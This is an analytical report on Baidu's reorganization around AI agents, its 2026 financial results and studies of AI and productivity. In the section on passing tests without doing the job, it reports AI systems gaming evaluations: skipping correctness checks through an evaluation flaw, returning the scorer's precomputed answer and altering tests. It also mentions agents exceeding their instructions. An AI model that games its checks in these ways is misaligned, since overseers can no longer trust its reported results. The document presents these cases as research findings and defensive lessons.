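In "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed jobs with two duties, only one of which the employer can measure. A strong reward for the measured duty draws effort away from the other. They discussed teachers, who might neglect curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depended on test results. In such cases, a fixed salary can be better than a bonus. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version of an AI agent's instructions can likewise push the agent's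 work toward what is scored, at the expense of what isn't.

Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that employers should put easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. This conflicts with Li's first principle. A Builder in Baidu's digital-human unit both develops a feature and tests it. If the unit rewards fast delivery, which is easy to measure, she has a reason that a separate tester wouldn't have to spend less time looking for defects that may not appear for months.

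### Passing the test without doing the job

AI systems have found many ways to get a good score without doing the work. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that evolved faster programs for graphics chips and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Users soon found that some of the programs did not work properly. Sakana explained that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it skip the check for correct results.

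Li, Wu and colleagues later compared Famou with Sakana's system on such programs and made the test harder to game. They allowed only a hundredth of the benchmark's usual margin of error and verified that the new programs did not rely on a standard library of ready-made operations.

METR, an American organization that tests AI models, found in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it instead found the answer the scoring program had already calculated and returned it. On another set of tasks, METR found cheating in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. This may be because o3 could read the scoring program in the first set but usually not in the second.

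"ImpossibleBench" (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made cheating easier to count by altering software tests to contradict the written instructions. A model could pass only by violating those instructions, for example by writing code to fit the faulty test or changing the test itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. Hiding the tests from the models brought cheating close to zero. An improvement loop needs feedback, so a company can't hide every test, but it can show the agent one set and keep another for deciding whether to adopt a change. Newer models may behave differently, but this precaution takes little effort.

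A program can also fit a test too closely without breaking any rules. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, had Famou and two similar systems evolve strategies for a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of boats. After 400 rounds, each strategy played against five opponents that had been available during its development and five it had never met. These are the averages of three runs with the same language model:

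| System | Games won against familiar opponents | Games won against new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Famou | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

ShinkaEvolve did best against familiar opponents but lost about two thirds of its games against new ones. Famou did better against new opponents, partly because its test changed along with its strategies. Each new champion joined the opponents that later strategies had to beat, and the hardest opponent counted double. These are Baidu's own experiments, and Famou used more computing power than the other two systems, so the results don't settle which system is best. But they support the view that a loop needs new tests as well as new solutions.

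Quick tests were also nearly useless for comparing good strategies. Scores from three games per opponent had a correlation of 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. Famou therefore used three games for a rough selection and 20 to confirm a champion. Similarly, a company that changes a workflow every day based on the previous day's results may mostly be reacting to chance.

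### When refinement crowds out exploration

A company that measures its results accurately and learns from them quickly can still become very good at a method it should have abandoned. James March argued in "Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning" (1991) that organizations tend to favor refining what they already do over trying something new, because the benefits of refinement come soon and fairly reliably, while those of exploration are uncertain and distant.

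Suppose a help desk answers customers by email and resolves 70% of problems on the first attempt. A loop that improves the wording of the emails could raise this to 80%. The company could also let an AI agent repair customers' accounts directly, which would resolve only 60% at first but 95% after a year of corrections. A loop that adopts only changes that improve the next month's score would never switch to direct repairs.

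Famou has a partial answer to this problem. In the capture-the-flag experiments, it chose which program to develop further with this formula:

*priority = average score + c × √(2 ln N / n)*

Here *N* is the number of choices so far, *n* is how often Famou has already chosen this program, and *c* sets the weight given to exploration. If *N* = 100 and *c* = 0.2, a program with an average score of 0.60 that Famou has chosen 50 times gets a priority of 0.69. A program with an average score of 0.50 that it has chosen five times gets 0.77, so Famou develops the weaker but less explored program next.

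A bad experiment at the help desk loses the company customers, whereas Famou loses some computing time when it tries a bad program. Similarly, the bakery could order 40 loaves on a few days to find out how many people want one, but it would have to accept some waste. A loop that penalizes every short-term loss would prevent both the help desk and bakery experiments, so a manager has to set aside a budget for experiments and decide how long each may run.

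### Which work suits a loop

Work is easiest to improve this way when it gives a clear result within seconds and failures do little harm. It becomes less suitable as results take longer or depend more on judgment, or when they come from events too rare to learn from.

| Work | Possible measure | Time until a result | What the measure may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster | Running time, with a check of the output | Seconds | Errors on unusual inputs |
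| Planning a ship's load | Extra container moves | Seconds in a simulation | Late trucks and damaged containers |
| Restocking a shop | Waste and empty shelves | Days | Customers who stopped coming |
| Caring for elderly people | Visits completed, falls | Weeks or months | Loneliness and loss of dignity |
| Entering a new market | Profit | Years | What another plan would have earned |
| Preventing payment fraud | Money lost | Years between cases | Fraud that nobody discovered |

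Care work is hard to improve with a measured loop because raising the numbers that are easiest to measure can make the care worse. A home-care agency can increase the number of visits per day by cutting conversations short, although for some clients the conversation is the main benefit. The agency can still use a loop to plan routes between clients, if the time saved goes to the visits. Strategy is also hard to improve this way, because a company enters a particular market only once and can't try another plan to compare the results.

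Rare failures are the most dangerous case, because a loop may remove the step that prevents them. Suppose the wholesaler phones a supplier whenever an invoice shows a new bank account, in case a criminal sent it. This fraud occurs once in 50,000 invoices, or about once every two years, so in most months the calls only take up time. A loop that scores the time spent on each invoice would drop the calls, and the measured time would improve. The company would discover the mistake only after it had paid a criminal.

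### What people still have to check

Someone at the wholesaler therefore has to decide which steps the loop may not remove, and read each proposed change before the agent uses it. AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions to reach a goal, so the company should use technical controls to prevent them from changing the measure, the test data or their own permissions.

An employee also needs to compare the score with the actual work. Checking 200 randomly chosen invoices a month, at three minutes each, would take her ten hours. After the 12 rounds in the example, she would find about ten errors, while the automatic measure would report about two in the same sample. Her checks would reveal the wrongly charged departments, and the team could add a check for this type of error to the measure. The invoices need to be chosen at random because those flagged by the agent would leave out the errors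 it can't recognize.

At Qingdao, staff review the agent's plan for assigning ships to berths and can drag a ship to another place on it before they issue it. This keeps a person in charge of the decision, but the review helps only if that person can still recognize a bad plan. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automation leaves people to handle the situations it can't, while taking away the daily practice that would prepare them. A planner who has approved 500 good plans in a row may also stop looking closely.

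Companies can test their reviewers as well as their agents. Airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage and recording whether the screeners notice. The wholesaler could mix a few deliberately wrong invoices into the monthly sample, and the port could have its planners draw up some plans by hand before seeing the agent's version.

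## Do Baidu's own figures show that the approach works?

Baidu's figures show that its employees use AI agents far more than they did a year ago, but they don't show whether reorganizing made the company work better. The internal figures mostly measure activity. The financial results for the third quarter of 2026 depend mainly on advertising and rented computing power, which have little to do with Li's three principles.

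### What the company-wide figures count

Li presented the main figures in his November speech, and Xinhua printed them. The third row of this table is the number of tasks divided by the number of agents.

| | A year earlier | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily active agents | 5,000 | 37,000 | 7.4 times as many |
| "Effective tasks" completed per week | 84,000 | over 1 million | about 12 times as many |
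| Effective tasks per week for each daily active agent | about 17 | about 27 | 1.6 times as many |
| Workspaces | not given | 4,300 | |
| Skills | not given | over 20,000 | |

If each agent had still completed about 17 tasks a week, 37,000 agents would have completed about 620,000. Most of the rise to a million therefore comes from the larger number of agents, and the rest from more tasks per agent. Each agent may have completed more tasks because agents had become more reliable, because employees had learned to use them better, or because employees were giving them shorter tasks.

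Li rejected token counts in May because they measure cost rather than value. Most of the figures in the table have a similar weakness. Baidu can raise the number of active agents by having employees set up more of them, and the totals for Workspaces and Skills presumably include some that nobody has opened for months. Only the number of effective tasks comes close to measuring what the agents achieved, but Li didn't define "effective".

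### What is an effective task?

Suppose AI agents in a sales department start 1,000 tasks in a week. They finish 900 without an error message, and employees use the results of 600. Of those, 250 replace work that an employee would otherwise have done, and the other 350 are extras, such as summaries of meetings that nobody used to summarize. The department could reasonably report 900, 600 or 250 effective tasks.

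The value of a million tasks also depends on how much work each one saves. The next table assumes that Baidu has about 30,000 employees who work 40 hours a week.

| Time saved per task | Hours saved per week | Equivalent in full-time employees | Share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 16,700 | 420 | 1.4% |
| 10 minutes | 167,000 | 4,200 | 14% |
| 1 hour | 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 83% |

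The last row is hard to believe, because a company whose agents did the work of 25,000 people would have much larger results to report. The other two rows are plausible, but one describes a small convenience and the other a major change in how Baidu works.

The agents also cost money, and checking their work may cost more than the tokens. Suppose an average task uses RMB 2 worth of tokens, and an employee who costs the company RMB 200 an hour spends three minutes checking the result. The check costs RMB 10, which brings the total to RMB 12, so the task has to save more than 3.6 minutes of work before the company gains anything. If each task saved one minute, Baidu would lose money on all million of them.

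### The claimed 40% rise in development capacity

A claim by Baidu vice-president Chen Yang comes closer to measuring results. He said research and development capacity per head had risen by 40%, according to 紫牛新闻, which gives neither a starting date nor a definition of capacity. If Baidu counts finished features of the same size and quality as before, 40% is a very large gain, compared with 15% for the customer service employees in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study. If it counts lines of code, the figure means much less, because an AI agent can write a long program as easily as a short one.

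An average per head can also rise when nobody works faster. Suppose eight developers finish ten features a month each and two others finish four each. The average is 8.8. If the two slower developers leave, the average rises to ten, a gain of 14%, although the company now produces fewer features. Baidu's number of developers may also have changed, since its spending on research and development fell by 7% in the third quarter, according to *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026), a contributed column by 快马财媒.

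Chen also said that more than two thirds of Baidu's non-technical staff write code. This is the only company-wide figure directly about job boundaries, and it suggests that many employees now do some work that programmers used to do. But an accountant who once had an agent write a spreadsheet formula may count the same as one who maintains a program the whole department uses.

### What Baidu could compare

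AI models improved greatly between November 2025 and November 2026. Baidu's employees would probably have used many more agents in that time even if their job descriptions had stayed the same. The rise to 37,000 agents therefore fits Li's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Baidu adopted better AI models without redesigning the company.

Baidu could separate the effect of reorganizing from that of the AI tools by comparing departments that had the same tools but reorganized at different times, as the customer service study did with individual employees. Li presented no such comparison, though Baidu may already have the data because its units started at different times.

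Baidu's company-wide figures lack a fixed point of comparison and a check on quality, but one of its technical projects had both. *AI业务收入占比又过半，百度押注智能组织的深层逻辑* (2026), a sponsored article in Caixin's promotion section that uses Baidu's data, describes ERNIE Evolve, a system that rewrites code to make the Ernie 5.5 Flash model run faster. Engineers decided in advance what the system should improve, which code it could change and which tests the result had to pass. In one test, the best version generated text about 6.2 times as fast as the original and passed every check for correctness. The team also recorded its failures, including a change that made the model 14% slower.

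### The third-quarter results

Baidu published its results on 16 November, four days after Li's speech. This table combines figures from 凤凰网财经's *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026) and 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026).

| | Third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | RMB 30.8 billion | −1% |
| Net profit | RMB 1.4 billion | from a loss of RMB 11.2 billion |
| Adjusted net profit | RMB 2.4 billion | −36% |
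| Core AI business | RMB 13.2 billion | +37% |
| – Cloud infrastructure | RMB 8.2 billion | +94% |
| – AI applications | RMB 2.6 billion | about 0% |
| – AI-native marketing | RMB 2.4 billion | −15% |
| Advertising | RMB 11.9 billion | −22% |
| Monthly users of the Baidu app (September) | 604 million | −15% |

Some of these lines overlap. Baidu appears to count AI-native marketing, which covers products such as agents and digital humans for advertisers, under both AI and advertising. In February, Baidu noted that the figures separating its core AI business from its older business came from unaudited internal accounts.

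The return to profit is a poor measure of how well Baidu did, because the earlier loss came from a RMB 16.2 billion write-down of long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2025, as Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss* explains. The adjusted figure, which leaves out such items, and operating profit before share-based pay are both more informative. Excluding the video service iQiyi, that operating profit fell by 24% to RMB 1.69 billion.

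Baidu has seven times as many active agents as a year ago, but slightly lower revenue and a lower operating profit. It could be one of the companies whose executives complain that AI isn't paying off. Baidu's accounts don't yet support Li's case, but they don't refute it either, since the J-curve allows for a period of poor results during a redesign.

The accounts do contain one possible sign of internal savings. In Baidu's business without iQiyi, revenue minus the direct cost of sales fell by about RMB 1.8 billion, but operating profit fell by only about RMB 0.5 billion, so other operating expenses must have fallen by roughly RMB 1.3 billion. For the whole group, 快马财媒 reports that selling and administrative expenses fell by 17%, along with the 7% fall in research and development spending. Savings from a redesign would appear in these expenses, but so would savings from canceling projects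 or spending less on promotion, and the accounts don't separate them.

### Why cloud growth says little about reorganization

Cloud infrastructure grew by RMB 4 billion, more than the RMB 3.6 billion by which the whole core AI business grew. Within cloud infrastructure, revenue from renting out AI chips rose by 191%, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). That revenue depends mostly on how many chips Baidu has and how many customers want them, and much less on whether its employees work in departments or in a network of tasks.

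The whole market was also growing quickly. The market researcher IDC estimates that Chinese companies' spending on models they use over the internet rose by 889% in the first half of 2026, according to the sponsored article. Baidu's revenue from outside customers for this service rose by 1,159% in the third quarter. The periods differ, but Baidu's sales grew about 13-fold after the market had grown tenfold, so most of Baidu's growth came from the growth of the market. IDC ranked Baidu fourth in China by revenue from language models sold this way.

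Reorganization may have helped a little. Baidu's forward-deployed engineers could have won some of these customers or persuaded them to stay, and the three largest chip-rental customers all signed multi-year contracts when they renewed in 2026. But cloud sales can't show that Baidu's customers benefit from AI, because by Li's own account a company can buy a lot of computing power and gain little from it.

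The cloud business also complicates Li's promise that an intelligent organization can be asset-light. Its customers can be asset-light partly because Baidu owns the computers they rent. Baidu spent RMB 7.3 billion on servers, chips and buildings in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year before and RMB 4.7 billion more than the cash its operations brought in. 凤凰网财经 calculated that Baidu's bank loans had roughly doubled since the end of 2025, to about RMB 51 billion. Baidu can afford this because it has RMB 277 billion in cash and investments.

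### Why falling advertising doesn't refute Li

Advertising fell by RMB 3.4 billion, for reasons mostly unrelated to how Baidu organizes its work. When someone asks the search engine how to remove a coffee stain, AI now writes an answer at the top of the page. The user reads it and leaves without clicking an ad for stain remover, so Baidu earns nothing. In August, 财新网's *百度二季度收入同比降4% AI搜索持续拖累广告业务* (2026) already described AI search as a continuing drag on advertising.

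Baidu says it has deliberately put user experience ahead of short-term income while changing its search engine, and it also blames competition. The Baidu app lost 104 million monthly users in a year, about 40 million of them in the third quarter. Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had 419 million monthly users in September, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile cited by 快马财媒. Faster software development might help Baidu compete, but it can't make users click on advertisements they no longer need.

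Advertising might also have fallen further without the reorganization. We would need a second Baidu that had kept its old structure to find out.

The 15% fall in AI-native marketing is slightly more awkward for Li, because he said intelligent organizations would be able to create and discover new markets, and this was one Baidu had found. A year earlier the business had grown by 262%, and Baidu called it a second source of growth beside its traditional business, according to 中国商报. But advertisers' budgets also affect it, and one bad year doesn't show that Baidu organized the work badly.

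AI applications are the most relevant line, because they include the agents that Baidu uses as examples of its own method. The team behind Dazi released more than 160 updates in six months, and Dazi itself wrote 90% of the code, according to Xinhua. Use has grown too. In September, the share of daily users who used AI features in Baidu's document library and online storage service was 60.7% higher than a year before. Yet revenue from AI applications stayed at RMB 2.6 billion. Baidu may be keeping prices low to attract users, which is common with new software. Until revenue rises, though, these products show faster development and more use without more income, which is what the executives complained about.

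### Departures and a restructured cloud unit

Two of the people responsible for Baidu's AI models left shortly before the speech. Wu Tian, who joined the machinery group Sany, had run the development of Baidu's foundation models for about a year and reported directly to Li. She had also been one of the main technical leaders of Baidu's first chatbot. 红星资本局 cites media reports that Liu Jing, who led the later stages of training for the Ernie models, left in early November.

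These departures are a practical test of Li's claim about poaching. If Wu's and Liu's teams recorded why they made their choices, including which experiments failed, their successors can carry on with little delay. The quality of the next Ernie models will be only a rough guide to whether that happened, because it also depends on computing power, data and the skill of the new leaders. The departures don't show that Wu or Liu disagreed with the reorganization.

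In late October, Baidu also broke up the intelligent applications division of its cloud unit. 红星资本局 describes this as making the company smaller and flatter, which fits what Li predicted in May. The change came after the third quarter ended, so it can't have affected that quarter's results.

### What Baidu sells to companies that agree with Li

Li has said repeatedly that AI applications will earn more in the long run than computing power or tokens, according to 快马財媒. Baidu therefore needs companies to use agents in their daily work, and it sells several products for this purpose.

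Dazi, called DuMate in English, is the general-purpose agent, and at Baidu World it became the single point of access to Baidu's more specialized agents. Baidu also gave outside developers access to Dazi's "harness," the software around an AI model that connects it to tools and controls what it may do. Dazi had 6.74 million monthly users by September, according to ChinaTechNews' *Baidu Highlights Massive AI Growth in Latest Financial Report* (2026), and QuestMobile ranked it tenth among Chinese AI apps that month.

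Kuku helps people create documents. It combines Baidu's document library and online storage service, and draws on 1.8 billion professional documents. It had 50 million monthly users worldwide in September, according to 网易智能's *百度Q3报：营收308亿，净利润14亿，AI业务收入132亿* (2026). Those users are weaker evidence of redesign than Dazi's, since a student can use Kuku to prepare slides without reorganizing anything.

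Famou, which searches for better programs by scoring many candidates, is the product closest to Li's third principle. Baidu says Famou has customers in 25 of China's 41 industrial categories. One of them, the laser company 海高激光, uses four robotic arms to cut a single piece of metal. Its engineers have to divide the cuts among the arms and order them so that the arms never collide. According to the sponsored article, this planning used to take four to eight hours and now takes about ten minutes. So far the company has completed the process for single workpieces and is still testing other types and batch production. The result is promising, but the engineers still plan the same cuts for the same machines, so it is stronger evidence for the software than for a new organization.

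### How the Token Exchange checks its suppliers

The Token Exchange lets customers choose among AI models, including those of Baidu's competitors. A dishonest supplier could advertise a large model but answer requests with a smaller one that costs less to run.

Baidu first checks the supplier's credentials. It then compares the model's "fingerprint" with that of the genuine model, which generally means sending both the same questions and looking for differences in the pattern of their answers. Baidu also tests the model's abilities, speed and availability. After a supplier joins, Baidu continues with spot checks and monitors calls as they happen, because a supplier could pass the first tests with the real model and switch to another later. The results go into a credit rating that customers can consider alongside the price.

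Such comparisons can be useful even when every supplier is honest. The testing firm Artificial Analysis compared suppliers of a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and the sponsored article gives two of the results. One supplier charged $0.41 per task and took about 49 minutes, while another charged $0.48 and took about nine. The cheaper supplier is fine for a report that runs overnight, but a customer service department would pay the extra seven cents for the faster one.

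In its first month, the exchange attracted more than 100 sources of supply and handled more than 50 million calls and 700 billion tokens a day. That is about 14,000 tokens per call, far more than a short chatbot question needs, so many customers are probably sending long documents or running agents.

Baidu calls the exchange neutral, but it has a conflict of interest because it lists its own Ernie models there and also rates the suppliers of competing ones. It could reduce this conflict by publishing its tests and letting an outside firm repeat them. Baidu does have some reason to be fair, because it earns service revenue even when a customer chooses someone else's model, and customers who distrust the ratings will leave.

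The exchange also gives Baidu an interest in token use, the measure Li rejected, because Baidu can earn more from selling or brokering tokens when customers use more of them.

### Does Baidu's motive matter?

Caixin's reporters traced Li's argument to Baidu's effort to find users for its agents, and the sponsored article is surprisingly close to their view. It says that once companies rely on AI for more of their core work, Baidu can hope for repeat purchases of models and services over many years instead of a single order for computing power. Baidu also made the connection in the headline of its English-language announcement, which presents the Token Exchange as a way "to Power Intelligent Organizations".

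Li may also talk about organization because a company with a lagging model benefits if customers decide that the model matters less. He said that competition in AI is moving from how strong a company's model is to whether its organization can make use of it. In August, Baidu's chief financial officer said the company would work to return Ernie to the first tier of foundation models, which implies that it had fallen out. Some investors fear that Baidu is behind Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to a Reuters report cited by 凤凰网财经.

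Baidu sells agents, so it has a reason to choose its best examples and to recommend agents where a simpler solution would do. Customers should give its success stories less weight than a study by someone with nothing to sell. Li could still be right, just as Detroit Edison's advice on motors could be right even though the company wanted to sell electricity. Baidu may also know better than an outsider why some agents fail, because it has watched many customers install them.

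A customer can also run its own test. The hotel group 海外海 used Dazi to build an agent that suggests room prices, using data from its own booking system and the travel site Ctrip. Baidu says room revenue at the hotels in the trial rose by 10%. Without asking Baidu, the group can look up how revenue changed at its other hotels in the same weeks. If it rose by 9% there because of a holiday, the agent added very little. If it stayed flat, the agent probably earned its cost many times over.

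## Do other companies gain more from AI when they redesign how they work?

Young companies probably gain more from AI when they plan their work around it, as an experiment with 515 start-ups suggests. The evidence is weaker for established companies, which Li was advising. Many of them use AI without changing how colleagues work together, but nobody has shown that redesign would raise their profits. Older American factories became less productive after they adopted AI. Li's premise that AI has brought poor returns is only partly right.

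### Have returns disappointed?

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives. More than half of the companies had invested in AI, though many smaller ones were only beginning. The survey pointed to gains in labor productivity, which varied by sector.

This doesn't contradict Li, who was talking about revenue and profit, not whether AI brings any benefit. A company can become more productive without earning more. Suppose AI lets every translation agency in a city do the same work in half the time. If the agencies then compete by cutting prices, their customers get most of the benefit, and each agency may make the same profit as before. Redesigning one agency would help it only until the others did the same.

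Executives who approved the spending also have a reason to judge its results favorably, so official statistics are a useful check. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The year-over-year increase for the second quarter was 2.2%, according to the bureau's *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026). From the second quarter to the third, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% overall but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

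These figures show no AI boom, but a moderate effect would be hard to see in them. If AI raised output per hour by 10% in a fifth of the country's work, national productivity would rise by about 2% in total, or half a percentage point a year over four years. The difference between the 2.1% and 3.6% growth rates is three times that. The national figure also averages companies that redesigned their work with companies that didn't, so it can't show whether redesigning helped. None of this evidence comes from China, where Baidu has most of its customers.

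Li's premise is therefore plausible for profits but doubtful for productivity. Some executives may also have been disappointed by a reasonable return because their software vendors had promised more.

### Start-ups that studied reorganized companies

The best evidence for Li's remedy comes from *Mapping AI into Production* by Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), an experiment in an online program for fast-growing start-ups. All 515 start-ups received access to leading AI models, credits to use them, and technical training. The researchers varied only the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. They randomly assigned 255 start-ups to study companies that had reorganized their work around AI and 260 to learn about general business topics, according to a summary by Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. One of the reorganized companies had automated all eight steps of collecting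 payments from customers. At another, a single product manager could release new features without a team of engineers.

The workshops addressed what Kim and colleagues call the "mapping problem", the difficulty of finding where AI creates value in a company's work. A founder who looks only at her own tasks may use AI to write emails faster but never ask whether the company could handle a customer's whole order differently.

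The levels in this table follow from the differences that Buteau reports, so they are approximate.

| | Workshops on general business | Workshops on reorganized companies |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 6 | 9 |
| Share with paying customers | 61% | 72% |
| Revenue (general business = 1) | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Outside capital the company wanted | $560,000 | $340,000 |

Start-ups that studied reorganized companies also completed 12% more tasks, while their demand for labor didn't change. Founders were randomly assigned to workshops, so the difference is unlikely to be due to better founders. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one start-up in the program that used AI to classify requests, check them against regulations and price its bids. It went from no revenue to $40,000 without hiring any technical staff.

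The revenue result needs more caution than the others, because the gains were largest among the most successful tenth of companies. In an extreme case, nine of ten start-ups could earn $1,000 whichever workshop they attended, while the tenth earned $11,000 after one workshop and $29,000 after the other. Total revenue would be 1.9 times as high after the second workshop, but the typical founder would have gained nothing. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the plan the researchers registered when the program began, limited this problem by capping extreme values and listed the amount of revenue as a secondary outcome. The main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of the company's progress, and whether the company still existed six months after the program. The paper came out in March 2026, too early to report survival.

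The researchers had enrolled 585 start-ups when they registered the plan but analyzed 515. Buteau reports that only 1.6% dropped out, presumably counting from a later date. If weak companies left one group more often than the other before that date, the comparison would be less reliable.

Buteau also reports an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%, but this isn't separate evidence. The method assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by getting founders to use AI in more ways, and divides the total effect among those uses. Compounding 26% over 2.7 additional uses therefore gives the same 1.9. If a founder also learned from a case study to charge more, the estimate would wrongly include that gain in the effect of AI.

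It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reorganizing. According to the registered plan, the workshops encouraged founders to build AI into their products as well as to rethink how they worked, and a start-up that adds a popular AI feature can sell more without reorganizing.

The experiment shows that founders who already had good tools and training gained from learning how others had organized their work around AI. This supports Li's case, because his audience had also already bought the tools. Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, goes further and concludes that profiting from AI is mainly a problem of workflow design, not of access to the technology. The experiment can't show which of the two matters more, because both groups had the same access.

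Start-ups differ from that audience because they have little to dismantle. To use Li's comparison, they were designing their first factory. A company of five people can change how it works in an afternoon because it has no departments to close. A bank has to make the change while serving its customers, and its employees' contracts, pay and promotions depend on the old structure.

### Habits that depend on colleagues

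*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 employees at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the employees, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the programs they already used for email, documents and video meetings. The researchers tracked what employees did for six months through records the software kept automatically.

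Employees who received Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the others, from a starting point of 11.7 hours. That average includes people who hardly used Copilot. The results imply that receiving it turned about 36% of employees into regular users, who used it in at least half of the weeks. If the whole saving came from them, each saved about 3.6 hours a week (1.3 ÷ 0.36), or 31% of their earlier email time. They also gained almost four hours a week of uninterrupted time.

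Time spent in meetings did not change, even though employees used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues think this is because an employee can decide alone to let AI summarize her inbox, but can't shorten a meeting unless her colleagues agree. This closely matches Li's diagnosis, because each person works a little faster while the arrangements between people stay the same.

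The researchers also suggest that if AI makes meetings more useful by taking notes, people may want to hold as many as before. Some shared work did speed up. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25% sooner, saving three days out of twelve, while documents they wrote alone took as long as before. So the difference between individual and shared habits doesn't fully explain the results.

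Having more colleagues with Copilot made no clear difference. But even in the half of the sample with higher coverage, only 37% of an employee's close colleagues had it on average, so few teams could have rearranged their work around it. The experiment added AI without reorganizing the companies, so we can't tell from it whether they would have done better by reorganizing.

Whether employees used Copilot depended heavily on where they worked. At one company, employees used it in only 6% of weeks on average, and at another in 75%. The employer accounted for about a quarter of the variation in use between employees, more than twice as much as their earlier work habits did. Dillon and colleagues suspect differences in training or management but had no data on either. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though their finding that it left meetings unchanged does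 not favor the product.

### One person with AI or two without

Li's first principle is that AI lets people work across the boundaries between jobs. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) tested something close to this at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In mid-2024, 791 employees spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs that combined a researcher with someone from the commercial side. Some of the individuals and some of the pairs had an AI assistant based on GPT-4. Experts then scored the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

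| | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

A standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from their average. A gain of 0.37 standard deviations means an average proposal by one person with AI would beat about 64% of proposals by one person without it.

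Adding a second person raised average quality by 0.24 without AI, but by only 0.02 with it. A company that used to put two people on this kind of task could get equally good work from one person using AI. This is direct evidence for Li's general claim that the best way to organize a task changes once AI can help with it.

Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a top proposal, which matters most to a company that will develop only a few. But they used twice as much labor as individuals. If two people with AI work separately, and each has a 7.7% chance of a top proposal, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 15%, the same as for a pair. Someone would then have to choose the better proposal. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time, compared with 37% for people with AI.

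AI also reduced the differences between professions. Researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial employees commercial ones, but with AI the two groups proposed a similar mix. Employees who rarely developed new products did about as well alone with AI as pairs that included someone more experienced, an effect that Baidu's Builders also depend on.

However, the employees only wrote proposals, and nobody had to make or sell the products. A commercial employee may write a convincing plan for a new razor with AI's help and still need an engineer to notice that the blade will rust. The experiment also lasted only a day, so it doesn't show what happens when people stop working with colleagues from other professions and so stop learning from them.

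### What happened in American factories

Data on whole companies cover more years and more kinds of work than these experiments, but researchers did not randomly assign companies to use AI. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data from manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. The AI of that time predicted sales, inspected products with cameras and scheduled maintenance, but did not include today's language models. About 23% of factories used some form of it by 2021.

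McElheran and colleagues scored each factory by how many kinds of AI it used. A factory one standard deviation higher on this scale had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. Using another method, which focuses on factories whose decision to adopt AI depended on the skills available to them, they estimated a loss of about 44%. They don't regard that figure as typical.

Over time, early users of AI grew faster than other companies on average. Among younger factories, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. This follows the J-curve, in which losses come before gains, but the early losses were not just an accounting effect. Unfinished goods piled up between production steps, spending on robots rose, and factories cut jobs.

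The growth figures leave out businesses that didn't survive. Suppose ten factories adopt AI, two close, and the other eight grow by 5%. The reported growth would be 5%, but an owner deciding whether to adopt AI also faces a one-in-five risk of closing.

Older factories suffered most of the loss, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as setting targets that every worker knows, reviewing performance figures regularly and looking for the root causes of problems. This is awkward for Li's argument because these factories did change their organization when they adopted AI, and the change appears to have made things worse. But the practices they gave up are very close to his third principle, so the finding is a good argument for adopting measured workflows and for keeping existing ones during a redesign.

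We can't tell from the data whether giving up the practices caused the loss. A factory in trouble might drop its weekly reviews because managers are busy with emergencies, and try AI for the same reason. McElheran and colleagues used several methods to reduce this problem but couldn't remove it completely.

They also found signs that AI can benefit factories that don't use it. Factories without AI had about 40% higher output per worker when their company used it at other sites. That number is surprisingly large and comes from the same kind of method as the 44% loss. If even a small part of it is real, a study of only the factory where AI was installed will underestimate the company's gain.

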